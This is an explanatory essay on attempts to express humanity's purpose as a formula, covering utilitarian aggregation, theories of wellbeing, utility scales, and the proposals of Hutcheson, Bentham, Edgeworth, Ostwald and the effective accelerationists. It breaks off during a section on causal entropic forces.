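# Whether a single equation can say what human civilisation is for

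## What a formula for human purpose would have to contain

A formula of purpose is a rule that assigns a value to every possible history or state of humanity, and the one with the highest value is the one to aim for. Philosophers, and later economists and others, have proposed such rules since at least 1725. Some are equations with symbols and a maximum to find, while others are principles that someone could turn into equations with a little work. Most belong to axiology, the part of ethics that deals with which outcomes are better than others, as distinct from what people ought to do.

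### Function, aim and good

Someone who asks what civilisation is for may want to know what it does, as a biologist wants to know what the spleen does. The answer would be a function, and it would be true or false whatever anyone thought of it. If civilisation works to spread its members' genes, it does so even if they all dislike the fact. Or the person may be asking about an aim that people already share or could agree to adopt, as the members of an expedition agree on a mountain to climb. Or they may be asking about a good that would hold whatever anyone chose, so that a civilisation unanimously devoted to something worthless would be making a mistake.

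It is easy to confuse what a being characteristically does with what is good for it, or with what is morally good. Aristotle identified the good for a being by looking at its function, or characteristic activity. He held that for humans this activity is reasoning, so the human good lies in reasoning well, which he took to mean reasoning in accordance with the virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that this appears to conflate what is good for a person with what is morally good. One can agree that an excellent human being is virtuous and still think that pleasure or power would be better for that person. The problem is at least as serious for a civilisation, because we can know what it characteristically does without knowing whether it should continue.

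Sea of Faith in Australia's *An Ethic of Civilisation* quotes a passage in which Albert Schweitzer calls the ethical perfecting of individuals and society the essential element of civilisation. He describes the will to civilisation as a will to progress that recognises the ethical as the highest value. This description combines an aim (something willed) with a good (a highest value), but neither implies the other without an argument. A formula can start from a function or an aim, but it then needs a further premise that the function is worth serving or the aim worth having.

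### The choices behind a formula

Many of the formulas either copy utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever brings about the greatest amount of good, or alter one part of it. The philosopher John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, breaks an old-fashioned version into four principles:

- Consequentialism: of the available acts, one should do the one with the best consequences.
- Personal good: the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people.
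- Additivity: that goodness is the total of individual people's wellbeing (how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it).
- Hedonism: a person's wellbeing is the preponderance of pleasure over pain in her life.

Broome adds that few modern authors would accept all four without reservation. A formula for human purpose doesn't need consequentialism. For example, if the police could prevent deadly riots by punishing a man they know to be innocent, someone could rank the history without the riots higher and still think it wrong to punish him.

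A formula that counts only personal good leaves out any value that a Vermeer might have in an otherwise empty universe, and nearly all modern utilitarians would at least add the good of animals. Even within human wellbeing, someone has to choose the value-bearer, the unit that the formula counts, which could be an experience, a satisfied preference or a whole life. Two lives could have the same total of good moments, though one starts badly and improves while the other goes steadily downhill. Some philosophers think the improving life is better, which a formula can reflect if it values whole lives but not if it only adds up moments.

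Additivity covers two steps. Before adding anything up, one needs interpersonal comparisons, judgements that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. Then comes aggregation, the step that combines many people's wellbeing into one number. The utilitarian way is the plain sum, where *G* is the goodness of the whole and each *g* is one person's wellbeing:

*G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + …

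John Rawls objected that this extends to society a principle that suits a single person. Someone may reasonably accept a bad year for the sake of a better decade, because the later gain compensates her, but a gain to somebody else does not. A milder response than Rawls's is to keep the addition and change what goes into it:

*G* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + *f*(*g*₃) + …

Here *f* is a strictly concave function, one whose graph flattens as it rises, such as the square root. This is the priority view, or prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On the standard reading, according to PhilPapers' *Priority and Prioritarianism*, "worse off" is meant in absolute terms and over a whole life. Suppose two people could have wellbeing of 1 and 9, or of 4 and 5. The plain sum favours the unequal pair, 10 to 9. With square roots, the totals are 4 and about 4.24, so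 the more equal pair wins. Derek Parfit, who named the view in a 1991 lecture, distinguished it from egalitarianism. The difference is visible in the formula, where each person's term depends only on her own wellbeing, so equality as such has no value.

Anyone writing the formula would also have to decide how to treat time and risk. They would have to decide whether wellbeing a thousand years from now counts as much as wellbeing today, and whether a certain hour of something worthwhile is as good for a person as an even chance of two hours or none. The average is one hour in both cases, but many people would think the certain hour is better.

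A formula for human purpose would also have to account for who comes to exist. Suppose ten people have wellbeing 6 each, and five more are added with wellbeing 2, leaving the original ten as they were. Total wellbeing rises from 60 to 70, although nobody has become better off, while the average falls from 6 to about 4.7. Broome shows that the average can also rise without benefiting anyone who was already there, if the people added are happier than average. Under any rule of aggregation, some way of adding people will raise the result without making anyone better off. If the concern behind utilitarianism was to improve people's lives, no choice of aggregation alone will capture it.

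### Three theories of wellbeing

All of this takes the individual *g*s for granted. In 1984 Parfit divided theories of what they measure into three types. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division "now-standard" but proposes a more expansive one.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who first clearly set out utilitarianism, thought the central facts about a pleasure were its duration and intensity, which suggests multiplying the two. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can produce a strange result. A soul waiting to be born may choose a very fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If the human gets 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster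 a hundredth of a unit, the oyster's total matches the human's after 800,000 years. Many people say they would refuse the oyster's life at any length. John Stuart Mill avoided this result by adding quality to duration and intensity, so that some pleasures outrank any amount of others, though critics have long doubted that his view is still hedonism.

Robert Nozick's imagined experience machine would give a person whatever experiences she most valued, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that she was plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just seem to do them. Hedonists can reply that this conviction itself helps produce pleasure, since people who pursue pleasure directly tend to miss it. According to the encyclopedia entry, a quick run-through of the example is not enough to dismiss hedonists.

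Desire theorists hold that a person's wellbeing consists in getting what she wants, whether or not she feels anything as a result. A parent who wants her children to prosper after her death gets what she wants if they do, even though she is not alive to feel it. Economists came to favour preferences partly because choices seemed observable and pleasures did not. But it is hard to decide which preferences to count. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning, with the supply free and guaranteed. A formula that counts satisfied preferences one by one would treat each dose as a gain for the addict. So desire theorists gave priority to preferences about one's life as a whole, and then to the preferences of someone fully informed. Even then, people disagree about Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options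 and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and some accept that this is the best life for her.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, make a life better, and not only because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Critics often call this view elitist because it implies that such goods benefit people who neither want nor enjoy them, so some theorists count the goods only when the person wants or enjoys them. A formula would also have to specify how much of one good makes up for a loss of another, which a list alone does not do.

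The same problem arises on a larger scale for value pluralism, the view that several things are good for their own sake and do not reduce to one. A hedonist can agree that many different things are valuable, but holds that pleasure explains the value of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports, among others, an argument from regret. A person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option she gave up, which would be odd if she had simply chosen more of the same thing over less of it. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* says that pluralism has become the dominant view in value theory only relatively recently. Pluralism does not rule out a formula with several terms, but pluralists disagree about whether some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit in which to trade them off.

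### Utility and its two meanings

A formula for human purpose would have to produce a number. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better or preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Giving Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3 represents her preferences, but so does giving them 1, 2 and 1,000, because only the order of the numbers has meaning on an ordinal scale like this.

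We can measure how far apart the destinations are in her preferences by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose that chance is 3/4. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok is also worth 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok is worth 4. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. A scale is called cardinal when the relative sizes of the differences are meaningful as well as the order.

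Utilities can be meaningfully added or averaged only if they are on a cardinal scale. Suppose two options have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and two others have 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Ordinal utilities only rank options, so the 5 could be replaced with 10 without changing the ranking, but the second pair would then have the higher average, 5.

Even a cardinal scale applies to only one person. Two travellers could have exactly the same numbers even if one's options run from living hell to a dream come true and the other's only from bad to quite bad. The numbers therefore don't show which of them would gain more from an upgrade to Cardiff. Broome reports that a great many economists concluded that they had to abandon utilitarianism, and kept only the Pareto principle, under which one state of affairs is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the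 other. That condition rarely holds when a choice affects many people, so the principle leaves most pairs of histories unranked.

These limits have been easy to overlook because the word "utility" has had several meanings. Bentham used it for an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, which he treated as the same thing (quoted in Broome 1991, *Utility*). Measuring utility in this tradition means measuring an amount of happiness. W. S. Jevons brought the term into economics in the 1870s, and economists came to use it for a person's good itself. Later they also gave it a technical sense, the value of a function that represents someone's preferences. In this sense, an option has more utility for someone if and only if she prefers it, whether or not it is better for her.

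Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that the double meaning has led economists and philosophers into mistakes, the worst of them about risk. The traveller's cardinal numbers came from her choices among lotteries, so they may reflect her attitude to gambling as well as the merits of the cities. If she prefers the certain hour to the even chance of two hours or none, then by the technical definition the second hour adds less utility than the first, even if it does her just as much good. Kenneth Arrow saw this in 1951. One could square every number on the scale and describe the same behaviour by saying that she maximises the expected square root, so the original scale has no special ethical standing. Treating it as if it did would let people's "tastes … for gambling" govern how society distributes income. The economist John Harsanyi took the opposite view, and the dispute continues.

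The sum and the priority formula conflict only if the scale of wellbeing is fixed beforehand. If an economist can relabel the square root of each *g* as "wellbeing", the priority formula with square roots becomes a sum.

### Some function, or a short formula

People who hope for an equation often confuse the claim that some function ranks all possible histories correctly with the claim that people could write such a function down as a short formula.

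The claim that a formula exists requires fairly few assumptions. Philosophers of very different persuasions accept that two cases can't differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. So if every history has a place in a correct ranking, one could in principle pair each complete description of a history with its place, and the result would be a function in the form of an absurdly long lookup table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), all sides generally agree that such functions are not moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

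Moral particularists attack the claim about formulas, though they usually write about right and wrong acts, not the whole course of history. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2018) describes one particularist thesis as the claim that no finite list of descriptive conditions yields a correct general principle of the form "under these conditions, the verdict is such-and-such". The best-known argument is that reasons change with their context. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. In Richard Holton's subtler version, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Selim Berker thinks particularists are committed to the stronger claim that no finite expression captures how reasons combine into a verdict, and he doubts that talk of a reason "counting in favour" of anything makes sense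 if that is true.

Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, reply that dependence on context can itself follow rules. McKeever and Ridge argue that wise people could not judge unfamiliar cases as reliably as they do unless their verdicts rested on a finite number of considerations, with a finite number of conditions determining when those considerations count. Their critics answer that moral skill may well fail in utterly novel circumstances, and humanity would face many of those in the long run. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, the finite set of principles might still fill a library if human values are too complex to compress.

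A short formula could also be correct but of no practical help. Philosophers distinguish a standard, which explains why something is right or good, from a guide, which people can usefully follow. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is useless to an investor, who does better with "have a diversified portfolio". Most utilitarian philosophers regard the principle of utility as a standard and expect people to live by more ordinary rules. A single convincing counterexample refutes an equation offered as a standard, but counterexamples don't refute one offered as a guide, provided that people who follow it do better than they otherwise would.

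## The sums of pleasure of Hutcheson, Bentham and Edgeworth

The oldest equations among these proposals rank people, not histories. Francis Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), wanted to work out how virtuous someone is from the good that she does. He took virtue to be benevolence, which nobody can observe directly, so he looked for a way to infer it from its effects. In the second edition, of 1726, he starts from:

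*M* = *B* × *A*

*M* is the "Moment of Good", the quantity of public good that an agent produces. *B* is her benevolence and *A* her abilities, such as sound judgment or patience with hard work. Dividing by *A* gives the quantity he was after:

*B* = *M* / *A*

People often do good partly for their own sake, so Hutcheson added a correction. The private good *I* that someone produces for herself is her self-love times her abilities, *I* = *S* × *A*. When she expects to gain from a good action, self-love works alongside benevolence, and *M* = (*B* + *S*) × *A*. When she expects to lose by it, self-love works against benevolence, and *M* = (*B* − *S*) × *A*. Solving each for *B* gives:

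*B* = (*M* − *I*) / *A* if she expects to gain

*B* = (*M* + *I*) / *A* if she expects to lose

Suppose a merchant with ability 100 does 60 units of public good, and a shopkeeper with ability 10 does 8. Before the correction, the merchant's virtue is 0.6 and the shopkeeper's is 0.8. If the merchant acted partly to gain 20 units for himself, and the shopkeeper gave up 1, the merchant's virtue falls to 0.4 and the shopkeeper's rises to 0.9. Hutcheson counted only gains and losses that the agent had in mind, so if the merchant's 20 units were an unexpected windfall, his virtue would stay at 0.6.

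Hutcheson thought this was joyful news for people of low rank, because no accident of fortune could keep anyone from the most heroic virtue. He also used the division by ability to argue that we don't approve of actions merely because they are useful to us. We think better of a small kindness if it was all a poor person could manage, but we don't like a barren farm any better when we learn that it yields as much as it can.

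The long title of Hutcheson's first edition mentioned an attempt to introduce a mathematical calculation into morality. Every later edition left those words out, according to Maynooth University's *Francis Hutcheson*. Hutcheson kept the equations until the fourth edition, when he removed them without withdrawing the theory behind them. He wrote in that edition's preface that some mathematical expressions had gone because they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers".

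"Useless" seems fair, because anyone applying the equations would first need to know *M*, and Hutcheson had no way to find it. The same part of the book contains the maxim that the best action "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". That maxim is much closer to a formula of purpose, but it doesn't define a unit of happiness.

### Bentham's seven circumstances

Jeremy Bentham offered a method of counting in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He listed seven "circumstances" that determine the value of a pleasure or a pain:

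- Intensity: how strong it is.
- Duration: how long it lasts.
- Certainty: how likely it is to happen.
- Propinquity: how soon it will come.
- Fecundity: the chance that more of the same kind will follow, pleasures after a pleasure or pains after a pain.
- Purity: the chance that the opposite kind will not follow.
- Extent: how many people it affects.

Bentham noted that fecundity and purity strictly belong to the act, not to the pleasure itself. To judge an act, one starts with a single person, adds up the pleasures and pains the act brings her immediately and later, and finds the balance. One then does the same for everyone else whose interests are at stake and adds up the balances.

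Suppose the residents of a street are deciding whether to hold a three-hour outdoor concert tomorrow night. Rain would cancel it, and the forecast gives an 80% chance of dry weather. Thirty residents want to go, and the noise would keep eight early risers awake. A dagger marks each number that someone has to invent.

| Circumstance | Each of 30 concertgoers | Each of 8 early risers |
|---|---|---|
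| Intensity, per hour | 4† | −10† |
| Duration | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Certainty | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Propinquity, as a discount for delay | 1† | 1† |
| Fecundity | 0.5† chance of a further 2† (new friends) | 0.6† chance of a further −10† (a tired day at work) |
| Purity | 0.2† chance of −3† (a hangover) | 0† |
| Balance | 10 | −30 |

For a concertgoer, intensity times duration times certainty is 4 × 3 × 0.8, or 9.6, and the later effects add 1 and subtract 0.6. Counting everyone affected, which Bentham calls extent, gives 300 units of pleasure against 240 of pain, so the street should hold the concert. But if the intensity of a sleepless hour is −14 instead of −10, the pains come to about 317 and the street should not hold it. Eleven of the numbers are invented, and the intensities must share one scale across all thirty-eight people. Even the multiplication is a guess, since Bentham does not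 say how to combine intensity with duration and certainty.

Bentham wanted people to keep this procedure in view, though he did not expect them to carry it out before every moral judgment or law. He thought their judgments would become more exact the more closely they followed it. He also argued that people already reason this way when they see their own interests clearly. The price they will pay for an estate depends on how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it, and how soon. But he conceded that they never think of the intensity of the pleasure it will bring, because that depends on what each owner will do with the land. Land prices therefore cannot supply a figure for intensity, which decided the concert example.

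### Edgeworth's integral

The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that he had a unit for intensity. Edgeworth, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of:

∫∫∫ *dp* *dn* *dt*

Here *dp* corresponds to a just perceivable increment of pleasure, *dn* to a sentient individual and *dt* to an instant of time. The integral sums the degree of pleasure over individuals and time. If three people enjoy themselves for two hours at five increments above neutral, the total is 30. When Edgeworth reprinted the article in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he added that the integral over time runs from the present to the indefinite future. This makes it a complete formula of purpose, because it gives a value to every possible future of sentient life. He left the number of enjoyers variable, so the formula also determines how many there should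 be.

Edgeworth took his unit of pleasure from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Its founder, Gustav Fechner, built his scale of sensation from the smallest differences that people can notice. Edgeworth proposed to count every just perceivable increment of pleasure as equal, whoever feels it and whatever causes it. He argued that if someone preferred one increment to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasurable, and so would consist of at least two increments. He did not claim to have proved his principle, and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equal when we are equally undecided about them. People act on that rule although they would find it hard to give a reason for it.

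The weak point is the step from one person to several. Suppose that two people seem equally joyful, but one can distinguish forty levels between neutral and her present mood, while the other can distinguish only twenty. By Edgeworth's count her joy is worth twice as much as his, although she may just discriminate more finely. Edgeworth could reply that "equally joyful" means nothing apart from the count. But then adopting his unit means deciding whose pleasure gets more weight, and we can't make that decision from psychophysics alone.

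The formula also has consequences for who should get what. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces them to a book of 1877, in which Edgeworth modelled each being's pleasure π as:

π = *k* (*f*(*y*) − *f*(β))

In this equation, *y* is the stimulus that the being receives and β is the threshold at which pleasure begins. The function *f* rises but flattens out, and *k* is the being's capacity for pleasure. Edgeworth then applied the model to the means of getting stimulus, such as wealth.

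If we hand out a fixed stock of wealth a little at a time, the first portion should go to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure, who gets the most from it. The next should go to someone else with the same capacity, because a second portion would give the first person less pleasure. Eventually another portion would give more pleasure to somebody in the group with the next-highest capacity, and that group starts to receive wealth too. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and people of greater capacity end up with more.

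For example, let *f* be the square root and the threshold zero, and let two people with capacities 2 and 1 share 100 units of wealth. Total pleasure is highest when the more capable person gets 80 units and the other gets 20. Their pleasures are then about 17.9 and 4.5, so the person with twice the capacity has four times the pleasure. The total is 22.4, compared with 21.2 for an equal split. Robert Nozick later took this to an extreme with the utility monster, an imagined being that gets so much pleasure from whatever it consumes that maximising the sum would mean sacrificing everyone else to it.

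Nobody had measured *k*. Edgeworth assumed that it rises with evolution, and he argued that "supposed differences of capacity" gave a utilitarian ground for the privileges of civilised people over savages, of the high-born and of men. He concluded that people below a certain capacity should have no children, though he accepted that such rules would need changing in practice. When critics objected that differences in capacity come from education, he replied that hardly anyone would still claim this, given what was known about heredity. But he thought that even unequal people should get equal shares in a famine, because no refined pleasure can make up for severe privation, and that politics might have to set a minimum for the lowest class.

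Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the mathematics. Peter Newman thought that Edgeworth had started with a happy utilitarian world and then brought in Social Darwinism and eugenics. Baccini replies that the theory was corrupted from the start by its assumption that people differ in their capacity for pleasure. The integral favours equal shares if capacities are equal, but implies that any real difference in capacity would justify unequal ones. It doesn't rank people by itself, and since nobody could measure the differences, Edgeworth was free to assume ones that matched the prejudices of his class.

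### Higher and lower pleasures

Edgeworth took it as an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, which is hard to reconcile with what John Stuart Mill had written. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, but he thought it absurd to estimate pleasures by quantity alone when we consider quality in everything else. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, describes Mill's test, which is to ask people who know two pleasures well which one they prefer. If all or nearly all of them decidedly prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is higher in quality.

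Edgeworth's integral has no place for a pleasure that outweighs any amount of a lower one, because enough of the lower pleasure will eventually add up to the same total, as the oyster's does to the human's. A formula could total the higher and lower pleasures separately and use the lower pleasures only to break ties in the higher. But ties would be so rare that the lower pleasures would hardly ever matter.

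Hauskeller argues in *No Philosophy for Swine* that Mill distinguished pleasures by quality to counter the charge that utilitarianism suits only pigs, and to accommodate the intuition that a human life is better than an animal's. Hauskeller thinks the attempt fails.

A hedonist's better reply is that differences in quality are really differences in quantity that we have failed to count. A difficult book may lead to years of later pleasures, which Bentham would count under fecundity. Edgeworth suggested that feeling may also flow faster in some states than in others, perhaps during intellectual work, so that an hour contains more of it. If he was right, Mill's judges may just be choosing the larger pleasure. We can't tell from their verdicts whether they are doing that or choosing something besides pleasure, such as knowledge. And if the difference is only one of quantity, the oyster's faint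 pleasure still eventually adds up to more than the human's. The hedonist then has to say that our intuitions about lives of 800,000 years are not very reliable, which may well be true.

### The experience machine

Mill's judges compare experiences, whereas Nozick's experience machine is an objection to counting only experiences. Edgeworth's integral depends only on how pleasant each moment is. If the feelings are the same, it gives equal value to a history in which people write novels and raise children and one in which they float in tanks and seem to themselves to do so. If the tanks are slightly more pleasant, it favours the tanks. Nozick thought that people want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. He thought they also want contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

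Some of the reluctance to plug in may come from attachment to the life one already has. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and to choose between staying and leaving for their real life. They split almost evenly when he told them nothing about their real life, but most chose to stay when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. So a bias towards the status quo probably explains part of the reaction to Nozick's case, but it doesn't explain why about half the students would leave a life they had no complaint about.

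Hedonists can also question what the preference is evidence of. People who pursue pleasure directly may tend to miss it, which the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "paradox of hedonism". If so, experience would teach us to care about truth and achievement for their own sake even if pleasure were the only good, and our horror of the machine would be a by-product of that useful habit. But a similar explanation could undermine hedonism itself. Herbert Spencer, whose evolutionary psychology influenced Edgeworth, thought that evolution had tied pleasure to whatever benefits the organism. If he was right, we would be drawn to pleasure whether or not it was good.

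The paradox of hedonism counts against using the sum of pleasure as a guide, though it does not refute it as a standard. A civilisation that aimed only at total pleasure might end up with less of it than one that cared about science and friendship.

### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

If there is no fact about whether one person's pleasure is greater than another's, pleasures cannot be summed across people, even if hedonists are right about wellbeing. Jevons accepted mathematical reasoning about a person's own pleasures but denied that anyone could compare the pleasures of different people. Edgeworth answered in *Mathematical Psychics* that the two tasks are equally difficult. He argued that a person's sense of time varies between occasions much as it varies between people, and that comparing even her own pleasures requires an unprovable axiom. He admitted that we can only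 infer what other people feel, but thought that a large number of rough measurements could make up for this. More measurements help with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but they would not correct a consistent tendency to underrate the pleasures of the poor.

The best-known denial that observation can compare different people's satisfaction is in Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Economists had argued that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that we can find out how each of them ranks the options, but denied that any observation could show that one got more satisfaction than the other. People make such comparisons every day, but he held that they had no place in economics as a science. He later told a story about a Brahmin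 who listened to an official explaining Bentham's principles and objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but did not see how to prove him wrong. If the Brahmin was right, Edgeworth's formula would have given him the larger share.

Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would continuously record the intensity of a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gave the total. Even this instrument might not let us compare one person's pleasure with another's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a cable that feeds one person's visual experience into another's brain. At first the sky looks yellow to the second person, which suggests that the two see colours differently, but when a technician turns the plug round, the sky looks blue. The technician could work out which way the plug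 should go only from the two people's own reports, and an instrument for comparing pleasures would need the same kind of calibration.

Robbins was arguing about what economists can claim as scientists. A formula for civilisation's purpose is an ethical proposal, so its author can openly assume that people have roughly equal capacities for happiness. Robbins himself thought that political calculations should usually treat people as equals. Harsanyi's later derivation of the sum from axioms still requires comparisons between people.

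Other hedonists reply that we can now measure much of what Edgeworth had to imagine. Psychologists ask people how they feel at random moments of the day, or how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and the answers agree to some extent with what friends and relatives say about them. Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, in *Back to Bentham?* (1997), set out conditions under which the area under a curve of momentary ratings gives the total pleasure of an episode. Edgeworth had imagined doing the same with readings from a machine, the hedonimeter.

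The ratings sometimes conflict with people's later judgments. Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier had patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgments of how bad it had been depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. A hedonist who accepts Edgeworth's integral has to go by the sum of the minute-by-minute ratings, even when the patient remembers the procedure differently.

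Happiness ratings don't overcome Robbins's objection either. One person's 7 may be another's 5, and the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the step from 7 to 8. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that stretching parts of the scale, in ways consistent with the answers, can nearly always reverse which of two groups is happier on average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has tried to make surveys comparable by returning to just perceivable increments of pleasure, but then a person who can distinguish forty levels again counts for twice as much as one who can distinguish twenty.

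Most researchers who average the ratings assume that differences in how people use the scale roughly cancel out in large groups. This assumption is reasonable for two neighbouring towns but much less so for people living a thousand years apart, whom Edgeworth's integral also requires us to compare.

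## Purposes derived from physics and evolution

Edgeworth could only guess at his unit of pleasure, whereas any laboratory can measure energy, and a joule is the same in everyone. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought that happiness followed from energy. He was unhappy as a professor in Leipzig and wanted to know whether to leave, so he spent several weeks working out the laws of happiness. He published the result in *Theorie des Glücks* (1905) and explained in his autobiography, *Lebenslinien* (1927), how he had arrived at it:

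*G* = *k* (*A* − *W*)(*A* + *W*)

*G* is the strength of a person's happiness. *A* is the energy that goes into activities and experiences she welcomes, *W* is the energy that goes into those she would rather avoid, and *k* converts energy into feeling.

His first attempt was *A* − *W*. It disappointed him, because people hardly need science to know they should do more of what they like. Then he remembered that overcoming difficulties had once made him happy in itself. He concluded that spending energy is also a source of happiness, so he included the total, *A* + *W*. He multiplied the two because he thought happiness disappears if either is zero.

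Here are some invented numbers, with *k* set to 1:

| | *A* | *W* | *A* − *W* | *A* + *W* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young professor | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Older professor | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Older professor after resigning | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

The two professors start with the same surplus, but the younger one is twice as happy because he has twice the energy. If his 10 and 6 change places in a bad year, the same energy lowers his happiness to −64. The older professor catches up by resigning and putting the energy he had spent on disputes into work he enjoys. Ostwald drew this conclusion about himself, gave up his chair in 1906, and wrote two decades later that he had never regretted it.

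But his reason for multiplying doesn't justify it. Neither kind of energy can be negative, so if *A* + *W* is zero, *A* − *W* is already zero. The formula multiplies out to *k*(*A*² − *W*²), so any increase in *W* lowers happiness. Obstacles add to happiness only if we count the energy spent overcoming them as welcome, and *A* − *W* alone would already include that energy.

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann objected in *Entgegnung auf einen von Prof. Ostwald über das Glück gehaltenen Vortrag* (1905) that the formula was arbitrary and that nothing justified the squares. If we replace the factor *A* + *W* with its square root, the young professor's happiness is 16 and the older one's after resigning is about 22.6, so they are no longer equally happy. Boltzmann also rejected the reduction of happiness to physical energy. In *Wilhelm Ostwald's Happiness Formula*, Szabadváry (1965) argues that Ostwald's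 success in applying thermodynamics to chemistry misled him into thinking it could explain psychology, society and even art.

Using the joule doesn't solve the problem of comparing people either, because nobody knows whether *k* is the same for any two of them. Even if it were, and energy could move between people, total happiness would be highest when one person had all the energy, which is a stranger result than Edgeworth's. With no resistance, for example, one person with 16 units of energy has a happiness of 256, while two people with 8 units each have a total of 128.

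### The energetic imperative

Ostwald meant the formula for individuals, but he also proposed an aim for civilisation. By the second law of thermodynamics, energy left to itself spreads out until it can no longer do work. Ostwald came to think that all culture is an attempt to delay this process and use the energy for human purposes first. He therefore saw the general task of culture as converting raw energy into more useful forms as efficiently as possible. By 1910 he had condensed this into an "energetic imperative": waste no energy, make use of it.

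Ostwald named the energetic imperative after Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. He first made the comparison half as a joke but later decided that his own rule was better. Kant's covers only how people treat one another, while the energetic imperative also covers what someone does alone. Ostwald even derived justice from his rule, arguing that injustice provokes resistance, which wastes energy.

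Efficiency is useful output divided by input, so somebody has to decide what is useful. A landmine factory can waste as little energy as a hospital. Ostwald takes the purposes for granted when he writes "for human purposes", so his imperative is advice about means. The derivation of justice has a similar weakness, since it gives no reason to object to an injustice whose victims are too frightened to resist.

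### The effective accelerationists

The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, draws almost the opposite lesson from thermodynamics. Someone using the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which they described as quickly put together.

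Effective accelerationists start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb energy from its surroundings. They take it to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, energy that has spread out). Living things do this, and they do more of it by reproducing. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy, and effective accelerationists see capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. They have no particular loyalty to biological life, and some expect that consciousness will have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

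The physics supports less than this, because the theorem cited in the notes doesn't by itself rank one possible future above another. The theorem, which Gavin Crooks developed from work by Christopher Jarzynski, compares a process with the same process run backwards. The reverse becomes exponentially less likely as the process produces more entropy. An egg is far more likely to break than to reassemble itself, but the theorem doesn't show that it is more likely to break than to stay in its box.

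*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also changes its aim partway through. It says that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, but that civilisation should turn it into "utility". A forest fire produces a great deal of entropy and very little that anybody wants, so it succeeds only by the first aim. To apply the second, we still need to know what counts as utility.

### An equation for keeping options open

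Another equation from physics might seem to supply a purpose. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures:

*F* = *T* ∇*S*

*S* measures how widely the system's possible paths spread out over a fixed period, ∇*S* points in the direction in which *S* rises fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force. When all the paths are equally likely, *S* is proportional to the logarithm of their number. If one position leaves eight paths open and a neighbouring one leaves two, the natural logarithms are about 2.08 and 0.69, and the force points towards the position with eight.

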